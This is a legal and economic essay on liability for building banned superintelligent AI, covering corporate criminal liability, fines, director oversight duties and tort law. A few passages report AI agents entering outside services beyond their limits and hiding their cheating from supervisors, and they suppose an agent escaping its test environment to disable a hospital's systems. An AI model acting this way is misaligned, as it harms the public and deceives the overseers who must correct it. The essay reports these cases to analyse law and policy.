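Under the broader American federal rule, a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden the conduct. In *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened to boycott a supplier, although his managers had told him not to.

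A single engineer who committed an offence by starting a forbidden training run for her employer could therefore make the company guilty too. Some courts have also combined what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In an AI company, an evaluator might know that a model can do research unaided, while a manager who hasn't seen her results knows that it is still training. Later courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge, because a company can then be convicted of a crime that nobody in it committed.

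English prosecutors long had to find a guilty person at the very top of a company to convict it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among several hundred was not senior enough for his fault to count as Tesco's. The rule helped large companies most, because their directors are furthest from the daily work.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits such a crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole company or a substantial part of it. The 2025 Crime and Policing Bill contained a clause extending this rule to every criminal offence. With that clause in force, the head of automated research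 at a large laboratory would probably count, but the leader of a 12-person team would not.

Section 22 of the British draft could make the senior-manager rule much harsher. If an engineer did forbidden work, her senior manager could be guilty as someone "partly responsible" for it, and that could make the company guilty too. The company might be convicted even if no senior person knew about the work.

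Parliament could instead copy the Bribery Act 2010. That Act makes a company guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An equivalent offence for ASI would require a laboratory to show that it had reasonable controls on what its staff could train. This is also a reverse burden, but it's easier to justify than the one in section 22, because a large company can afford compliance staff and records and can't be imprisoned if it fails to prove its defence.

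### What a fine would cost

Section 17 of ControlAI's draft caps the fine for developing ASI at £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The main cap is the same as the maximum penalty in the Online Safety Act 2023, a law written mostly for internet companies with substantial revenue.

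| Company | Turnover in the previous year | Maximum main fine | Maximum further fine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI developer | $40 billion | $4 billion | About $5.5 million |
| British subsidiary of a foreign group | £100 million | £18 million | About £13,700 |
| Laboratory with no product | None | £18 million | Nothing |

For the first company, a violation lasting 90 days would add about $490 million to the $4 billion. A company could still regard this serious penalty as worth paying if it expected to earn far more from superintelligence. Since each day of continued activity is a new offence, a prosecutor might seek the 10% maximum for each day, which would add up to a full year's revenue after ten days. The much smaller daily fine suggests that the drafters did not intend this, but they should rule it out explicitly.

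The fine is weakest against a laboratory that spends investors' money and sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. At $1.33 to the pound, £18 million is about $24 million, or 0.8% of what it had raised, and the daily fine would be zero however long the work went on.

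The draft allows a larger fine for hiding a prohibited project than for running it. Sections 19 and 30, on destroying records and defying inspectors, set no maximum fine, and English law has no general limit on fines for offences tried in the Crown Court. Forfeiting its weights, code and chips would hurt a laboratory more than an £18 million fine, but a laboratory that rented its chips would still have most of its cash.

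A foreign group could also limit its potential fine by putting the project in a British subsidiary. The draft refers to the turnover of the "person" who commits the offence, so the parent's revenue wouldn't count unless a court also convicted the parent. Parliament could close both gaps by using the whole group's turnover and adding a third way to calculate the cap, such as the amount spent on the forbidden project.

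In *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981), the law professor John Coffee argued that cash fines fail when the penalty needed to deter a crime exceeds what the company can pay, and proposed making the company issue new shares to a fund for victims instead. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, so a 10% stake would have been worth about $3.2 billion. But that value would fall sharply if a court declared the company's main project illegal, so a share fine would work better against a company that also had a lawful business.

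Tom's Guide reports that the American bill provides for fines. The general federal statute caps the fine for a company convicted of a felony at $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. A laboratory with no revenue may have made no gain, so Congress should set a much larger figure in the bill itself.

### The corporate death penalty

Accounts of the bill's "corporate death penalty" differ. MeriTalk, working from the sponsors' summary, describes a legal action that would dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text when they announced the plan. Tom's Guide later described a narrower penalty in the introduced bill, under which a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and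 assets connected with the violation. ExecutiveGov reports that the sponsors still used the phrase "corporate death penalty" when they introduced the bill.

The two accounts may describe different kinds of charter. According to Stan, once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. Withdrawing that charter would end Google's work on advanced AI but leave its search engine running. For a laboratory that works only on advanced AI, losing the charter would be close to dissolution.

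Full dissolution is more complicated because states charter most American companies. Delaware's attorney general can already ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. But the founders could register another company the next day, and the staff would still know how to build the system. Dissolution would stop a project only if the government also took the weights and code and kept the leaders out of the industry.

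The model weights would be a problem in any winding-up, since creditors normally expect the liquidator to sell whatever is valuable. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists supervising the destruction of ASI among the new agency's tasks. The law should put destruction ahead of the creditors' claims. Otherwise, a bankruptcy judge might have to consider bids for a prohibited system.

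Critics object that dissolution punishes people who did nothing wrong, including most employees, customers, lenders and pension savers. A hospital that had built its records system on the company's model, for example, would need a replacement quickly. Supporters can answer that investors accept the risk of losing their money, and that the aim is to stop a dangerous organisation, which a fine may not do, but this does little for customers such as the hospital.

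Prosecutors would also probably avoid using it. In October 2024 TD Bank's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. The group paid about $3 billion and regulators capped the size of its American retail business. Congress had created a power to close national banks convicted of money laundering, but the bank kept its charter. Boeing avoided a conviction in 2025, when prosecutors dropped a fraud case over its 737 MAX aircraft in return for an agreement worth about $1.1 billion. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. A conviction could have threatened Boeing's government contracts, and an AI company that supplied the armed forces would have a similar argument against conviction.

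The fear that convicting a company will destroy it, which dates from the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, may be exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. However, prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies, and none of the convictions he studied led to compulsory dissolution.

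Under the federal sentencing guidelines, if a company operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the judge should set a fine large enough to take all its net assets. That rule would suit a laboratory founded to build ASI in secret. If the company has a large lawful business, a court could instead take away its AI division and transfer the useful services to a new owner. American courts have approved a similar 2025 plan to replace Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, with a company that has a public mission.

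### Guilt by position

Under the responsible corporate officer rule, American courts can also convict a company's leaders without proof that they took part in the crime or knew about it. The rule comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicine. Five of the nine justices held that Congress could put the burden on people with the power to protect the public, because patients couldn't protect themselves.

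The Court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. He was fined $250 after inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse, though he said he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court held that prosecutors need only show that an officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

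Some later sentences have been heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two executives of an Iowa egg company, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

Under a similar rule for AI, a chief executive who could have stopped a prohibited training run could be guilty even if he had never heard of it. Executives could then no longer escape liability by avoiding bad news. But the rule developed for minor offences, usually with a maximum of one year in prison, and a 20-year sentence on the same basis would be hard to defend. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a case about an unregistered machine gun, the Supreme Court treated a harsh penalty as a sign that Congress had meant to require a guilty mind.

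The reported American offence, by contrast, depends on what a decision-maker recklessly did. Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, was held liable for his decisions in a coal mining case. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, prosecutors used memos and recordings to show that he had put production ahead of safety rules. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum for that offence.

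Congress could use both kinds of liability. Guilt by position would suit offenses that break clear rules and carry short sentences, such as failing to report the size of a training run. Long sentences should require proof of what an executive knew and decided.

### What Delaware directors owe the company

Delaware directors can owe their own company money for letting it break the law. Judges rarely second-guess business decisions that directors make honestly and on reasonable information, but they don't defer to a decision to break the law. In a 2011 case brought by shareholders of Massey Energy, the Delaware judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors may not break the law for profit, even if the profit exceeds the fine. A board that went ahead with ASI because it expected to earn more than a $4 billion penalty would breach its duty to shareholders.

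The oversight duty covers directors who let violations happen. It comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting legal risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignore the risks it reports. In either case, they must know that they are failing to do their job, so carelessness is not enough.

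For years such claims almost never succeeded. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, although safe food was essential to the business. Managers had followed some safety rules, but the directors still had a duty to supervise them.

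A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. The directors had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and they treated the first 737 MAX crash largely as a public relations problem. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, another judge held that officers, such as a head of personnel, also have an oversight duty. They must watch for legal risks in their own areas and report serious warnings to those above them. The same judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings, even if imperfectly.

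Most Delaware companies also have an exculpation clause in their charters, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause can't cover bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2022 companies have been able to protect some officers in the same way, but not against claims that belong to the company, which include most oversight claims.

### A warning reaches the board

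Suppose federal law forbids training a model that can carry out AI research without human direction. Halfway through a $500 million training run, a safety evaluator tells the chief scientist that the model has started designing useful experiments and may gain this prohibited ability before the run ends.

If the chief scientist keeps this from the board to protect the schedule, he may breach the duty recognised in the McDonald's case. The directors' position depends on whether they had set up a way for such warnings to reach them. If the company trained frontier models and no director had ever asked for safety results, their position would be much like that of Blue Bell's directors.

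If he does pass on the warning, how the board responds matters more than whether its decision turns out to be right. If the directors stopped the run for two weeks, hired an outside tester and took legal advice, they would probably owe nothing, even if the tester wrongly concluded that the model was below the line and the finished model later caused great harm. If they instead thanked him for his memo and moved on to other business, a judge could infer that they had consciously ignored a warning, especially if later minutes never mentioned it.

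The worst response would be for the directors to accept that the run was illegal and finish it because a rival might get there first. Strine condemned this conduct, and an exculpation clause would not protect them. Finishing the run would also be strong evidence of recklessness in a criminal trial. A director who voted against finishing it would be much safer under Delaware law, but under section 22 of the British draft she might still have to show that she had taken all reasonable steps.

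A vague definition of ASI makes all these claims harder. Directors who honestly believe that a system does not meet the "most domains" test are not knowingly breaking the law, and lawyers could often give them a respectable opinion supporting that belief. A limit on computing operations would leave much less room for such opinions.

Without a ban, directors' duty of oversight has little effect on dangerous but legal research. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its products to reach thousands of customers. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim against the company's directors, partly because they had not allowed it to break any law. Boards at AI companies have since had clear warnings about their own systems. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models had entered Hugging Face and four other public services. Axios adds that the agents tried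 to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Under a ban, shareholders could cite a similar incident as a warning to directors about a central legal duty.

### Who can sue, and who gets the money

Directors owe their duties to the company, so the claim belongs to the company. Since a board is unlikely to sue its own members, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. They must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors couldn't judge the claim impartially. They have to show this with specific facts before they can use the court's powers to get evidence from the other side. Many oversight claims fail at this stage.

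Shareholders usually look for those facts by inspecting the company's records. In March 2025, Delaware limited inspection mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers given to the board, which made emails and chats much harder to get. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, but shareholders might never learn of a warning that circulated only in private messages.

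Companies can also leave Delaware for a state such as Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion. Private laboratories have fewer shareholders, many of whom are employees or investors who support the project.

Money recovered in a successful suit against directors goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing, and the families of the crash victims had to bring their own claims. In 2025, Meta's current and former directors settled a user privacy case for $190 million on the second day of trial, after shareholders had sought about $8 billion. The loss that directors have to repay can include a fine on the company, so a $4 billion penalty for illegal AI research could in theory lead to a $4 billion claim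 against them. Few boards could pay that, and anyone injured by the AI system would still have to sue separately.

Shareholders may also want the company to build more AI. In 2024 pension funds brought a derivative suit in Delaware alleging that Elon Musk had diverted AI staff and chips from Tesla to his own company, xAI. In June 2025 an Apple shareholder sued over promised AI features for its Siri assistant that had not arrived. Such cases protect investors from disloyal or misleading managers, but they also pressure directors to keep up in AI. A ban would at least give a board a legal reason to resist that pressure.

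### Public benefit corporations

Several AI developers have a legal form meant to give more weight to interests other than those of shareholders. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and the OpenAI business created in an October 2025 restructuring both have this form.

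Members of the public still can't sue to enforce that balance. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Directors also have wide discretion in weighing the interests. Under this form, a director can't claim that the law required her to put profit above public safety. But she doesn't have to stop dangerous research, and a company can change its form, as Musk's xAI did when it gave up its Nevada benefit corporation status in 2024.

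Public officials may get more from negotiation. Before OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. She could oversee the restructuring because a non-profit controlled the company, and she has no similar power over an ordinary start-up.

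*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, doubted that unusual corporate structures can resist commercial pressure for long. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 supports this. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The dispute was about trust in Altman, so it is weak evidence of how a board would behave if continuing the work were a crime.

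### British directors and disqualification

Directors of British companies must act in the way they honestly think will promote the company's success, while considering employees, customers, the community and the environment. They must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Shareholders need a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim, and judges seldom overrule directors on how to balance these interests. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 Shell shares, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy.

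The British oversight duty has more force when the government enforces it by having directors disqualified. In 1995 Barings Bank collapsed after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, hid losses of more than £800 million. The government asked the courts to disqualify several directors who had failed to supervise him. In *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), the judge held that directors may delegate work but must still understand the business and supervise the people they delegate to. He disqualified three of them for between four and six years. No shareholder had to sue, and the government didn't have to prove that the directors had acted in bad faith.

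ControlAI's draft doesn't mention disqualification, but the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 would probably apply. If someone is convicted of a serious offence connected with running a company, a court can ban him from managing companies for up to 15 years. The government can also seek a ban in the public interest if a director's conduct shows that he is unfit, so it could act even without enough evidence for an ASI prosecution. Anyone who breaks a ban faces up to two years in prison and personal liability for debts a company incurs while he is helping to manage it.

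Disqualification is better suited to financial misconduct than to dangerous research. A disqualified chief executive could not help manage another AI company, but he could join one as a scientist and design its next model. The American bill's ten-year ban from the AI industry would prevent that. Parliament could add a similar ban to the British draft and let courts impose it on executives whose failure of supervision was serious but did not deserve prison.

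## Where tort liability falls short for catastrophic harm

Disqualifying a chief executive does not compensate people whom an AI system has already injured. They have to sue in tort, which helps only if they can prove their case and the company can pay.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because her doctors can't see her allergy records, and her husband sues the developer for negligence. He must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her death, and that the law compensates this kind of loss.

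The duty is fairly easy to establish. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the husband doesn't need a contract with the developer. The duty is more limited for purely financial losses, so a caterer that lost orders while the hospital was closed would usually get nothing.

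Breach is harder to prove. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The husband therefore has to name a precaution, such as a stronger barrier between the agent and the internet, and show that a reasonable developer would have taken it. Courts do not normally accept the argument that the developer should not have built the system at all.

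Under product liability, the plaintiff would have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the death. In theory he would not have to prove carelessness, but for claims about a bad design, many American courts require proof that a reasonable safer design was available, which is close to the same inquiry. Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim against a chatbot company go ahead after her teenage son's suicide. No American law shields software from tort claims in general, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, so judges can extend the old rules case by case.

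### What a ban would add

A ban would help claimants most in proving breach, because the developer would have broken the law by building the system. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in itself, while in others it is only evidence of negligence. Either way, the statute must be designed to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the claimant.

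The English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874) shows how that condition can defeat a claim. A shipowner had failed to provide the animal pens that regulations required, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. The claimant lost because the regulations were meant to stop disease from spreading, not to stop sheep from drowning. A developer whose banned model had leaked medical records could argue that Congress was worried about machines overthrowing the government. That argument would be weaker if the ban stated that it also protects people from injury and loss of property.

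The husband would still have to prove causation. If the developer had exceeded the computing limit during the American pause, it could argue that a smaller, legal model would have shut down the hospital just as easily.

Under English law, breaking a criminal statute gives a victim a right to sue only if Parliament intended it to. Judges rarely infer that intention from a law that protects the whole public and sets its own penalties, as ControlAI's draft does. A conviction would still help a victim who sues, because under the Civil Evidence Act 1968 a civil court treats a convicted defendant as having committed the offence unless he proves otherwise.

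A ban might also open a route to strict liability. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create a serious risk of harm even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same group. A legislature that banned frontier AI development outright would have accepted much of his argument, because it would have decided that even careful development was too dangerous. Judges would not have to agree, however. The English equivalent, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), would not help the husband because it does not cover personal injury.

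Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, arguing that it takes better account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He would also let a claim go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model had behaved much like a human criminal, as the agent in the hospital example did. His point about benefits is strong for general-purpose models but weaker for a system that a legislature has already judged not worth having.

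### The law in 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies strict liability to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a European ban on certain systems could help claimants. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect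 or its causal link to the damage is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive's limits matter more for a banned project. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. Commercial use inside the company counts as putting a system into service, but only if it takes place in the Union. A model that escaped from a test in California would probably fall outside the directive, even if it did all its damage in Germany. A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. Only natural persons can claim, so the husband could sue but the hospital could not. Even natural persons cannot claim for equipment or data that they use exclusively for work.

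Claimants may also have to wait for national laws, because an injured person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet turned into law. In June 2026 Hungary was the only member state that had adopted such a law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

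The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The proposal, made in September 2022, would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Fault claims therefore remain a matter for national law, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, and the hospital would have to rely on that law.

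Britain is further behind. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed extending the regime to software and AI systems and presuming a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

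### No claim before the injury

In English negligence law, people cannot claim damages merely for being exposed to a risk. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating* (2007), workers who had breathed in asbestos developed scars on the lining of their lungs. The scars were harmless but were a sign that the workers had an increased chance of a fatal disease. The House of Lords rejected their claims because it did not count the scars, the risk or their worry about it as damage.

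American federal courts reach a similar result through the rule on standing, which requires a claimant to have suffered a concrete injury or to face an imminent one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly labeled 8,185 people as possible terrorists in their credit files. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 whose reports the agency had not sent to any business could not claim damages.

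An injunction suits a future danger better than damages do, if the danger is close enough. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court rejected the case in 2010, partly because a speculative fear is not an injury. People who fear superintelligence have better evidence, since AI companies have reported escapes by their own systems and many leading researchers share the fear. But they would still have to persuade a judge that a particular training run would soon endanger them.

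A ban would not let ordinary citizens stop a forbidden training run themselves, so that would fall mainly to public officials. In *Gouriet v Union of Post Office Workers* (1977), the House of Lords held that a private person generally can't get an injunction merely to prevent a crime, because enforcing the criminal law is the Attorney General's job. In the United States, Congress can create a right to sue, but a claimant in federal court must still show an injury. State courts can be more flexible.

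### Proving causation

Suppose a terrorist group releases an engineered virus after months of consulting an AI model. Experts think there is a 40% chance that the group would have failed without the model. Every victim's claim against the developer fails, because each victim must show that the group probably would have failed without the model. The developer pays nothing, although by the experts' estimate it is responsible for 40% of the expected harm. If the estimate were 60%, the developer could be liable for all of the harm.

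Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), former workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Scientists could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held that showing an employer had materially increased the risk was enough to establish causation. Later judges have kept the exception narrow. It would be a large step to extend it to a case involving several AI models, a group of terrorists and the public research they had all used.

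Claimants also need documents that only the developer has. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier AI companies' practices as often highly opaque. Courts can order a company to disclose its tests, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating risks at all. If a company tests its model and finds that it can help design a virus, the result is strong evidence for a future claimant. If the company never ran the test, the claimant can argue that this was careless, but must then prove what the test would have shown. A ban that made testing compulsory would reduce the advantage a company gains by not testing.

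### Misuse by other people

The developer could also argue that the terrorists' own crime caused the harm. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, victims sued the companies that had made the ammonium nitrate used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the bombers' deliberate crime was the real cause of the deaths and that the manufacturers could not have been expected to foresee it.

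AI developers would find it harder to argue that they could not foresee misuse, because several publish assessments of whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. A ban that listed such help as a forbidden capability would weaken that argument further. The claimant would still have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, not just that the crime was foreseeable. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Taamneh*, a company is also rarely liable for aiding a criminal just because it served him along with everyone else.

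The new European rules are better for victims on this point, because a company's liability for a defective product does not shrink when a third party's act also contributes to the damage. This applies even when the third party is a hacker who exploits a security flaw, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). But the victim must first prove the defect, and a model that answers a chemist's question correctly may be working as designed rather than defective.

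### People who are not yet born

Someone who does not exist can't bring a claim. Courts often compensate children for injuries they suffered in the womb if they are later born alive, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent future generations from being born. Tort law does not count that loss. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court became one of the few courts to let people sue on behalf of future generations, but the plaintiffs, a group of children, were suing the government over logging licences and did not ask for damages.

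Time limits are another obstacle for people born later. Under the European directive, the right to compensation usually ends ten years after a product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

Tort law undervalues even the deaths of people now alive. In England, a victim's family can claim lost financial support, funeral costs and a fixed bereavement award, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Only close relatives, such as a spouse or the parents of a minor, qualify for the award. A wrongdoer who kills a single adult without dependants may therefore owe little more than funeral costs. American safety regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a rule is worth its cost. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers changing how courts assess damages for loss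 of life, which would make sense even if nobody ever built ASI.

### Races between developers

A company can make the world more dangerous without its own system hurting anyone. Suppose it publishes details of a new model that let slower rivals nearly catch up with the leading company, which responds by cutting its safety testing from six months to two. Weil (2024) uses a similar case in *The limits of liability* and concludes that holding the company that published the details liable for the resulting harm would be neither feasible nor appropriate. The chain of causes is too long, and every other company in it made its own choice.

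Competitive pressure can also weaken the effect of liability on a company that would otherwise be careful. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that moving staff and computing power from new capabilities to safety may let a less careful rival win the market. It quotes Elon Musk, who said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that others would build them anyway. A company that thinks this way may see a possible lawsuit in five years as less urgent than the risk of losing to a rival this year.

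A ban addresses competitive races better than tort liability does because it applies the same rule to every developer within its reach. It also gives each company some assurance that being cautious won't put it behind a domestic competitor.

### Courts that may not survive, or can't collect

If an ASI defeated the state, there might be no court to hear a claim, and a company that controlled the ASI might be able to ignore a judgment. A rational developer would therefore give no weight to damages in the cases that most worry supporters of the ban.

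Less extreme disasters can also leave victims with a judgment they can't enforce. Weil notes that a foreign developer may have no substantial assets in the country where people were hurt, and he suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's awards. Governments often have immunity from tort claims. Even when they waive it, taxpayers pay the damages, so the officials who took the risk have little financial reason to be careful.

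### The judgment-proof problem

Even if everything else worked, the company might not have enough money. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this case with a simple model. Let *x* be the cost of the company's precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *L* the harm an accident would do, and *A* the company's assets. For society, the best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

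*x + p(x) × L*

Under strict liability, a company without insurance that cares only about its expected costs minimises a different sum:

*x + p(x) × min(L, A)*

A liable company pays min(*L*, *A*), the smaller of the harm *L* and its assets *A*, because it can't pay more than it has. If its assets cover all the harm, it pays the full amount, so liability gives it the right incentive. If its assets are smaller than the harm, it takes too little care, because it doesn't pay for the rest.

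Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets runs a project that has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, so this harm would be about three times as large. The company could halve the risk by spending $50 billion.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 0.5% |
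| Expected harm | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| Company's expected payment | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost to society, including the precaution | $500 billion | $300 billion |
| Cost to the company, including the precaution | $10 billion | $55 billion |

The precaution would prevent $250 billion of expected harm but save the company only $5 billion, so the company doesn't take it. The company would need $10 trillion in assets before the precaution saved it as much as it cost. At the level of care the company prefers, the last dollar it spends prevents $50 of expected harm to everyone. Society would want it to keep spending until the last dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm.

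Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In this example, a court using Hand's formula would certainly consider the $50 billion precaution reasonable, so a company that took it would avoid the whole $10 billion expected payment. That saving is still too small to justify spending $50 billion, but it would justify a precaution costing $8 billion. Under strict liability, the same company would refuse an $8 billion precaution that halved the risk, because it would save only $5 billion in expected payments. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, links Shavell's comparison of the two rules partly to his assumption that care takes effort rather than money, so the comparison may not hold in every case.

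The model also predicts that companies will start projects they should not. If the company in this example expected to make $100 billion from the project, it would go ahead because it expects to pay only $10 billion in damages, even though the expected harm to society is $500 billion. Shavell's own example was an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

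These figures overstate the incentive tort law gives the company to take precautions, because they rest on two generous assumptions. The first is that victims always win. If they had only an even chance of proving their case, the precaution would save the company only $2.5 billion. The second is that the company would still have its $1 trillion after the disaster. Much of an AI company's value consists of profits investors expect in the future, and these could vanish on the day its system caused a catastrophe.

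However, the model includes only the company's money. Executives also have reputations, consciences and families, and might well pay for the precaution if they believed the 1% figure. But executives who believe their own system is safe, or expect a rival to build it anyway, may feel little of this pressure.

Shavell discussed several remedies, including compulsory insurance, safety regulation and criminal liability. He thought fear of prison might make people take enough care when the risk of losing their assets would not, but he added that punishment is also costly for society. This deterrent effect is probably the strongest economic argument for the prison terms in the two bills.

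### What PG&E's victims received

The bankruptcy of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, is an example of claims exceeding what a company pays. PG&E's equipment started a series of wildfires, including the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California law can make a utility pay for property damage from its equipment without proof of fault, so the victims' legal position was unusually strong, but PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

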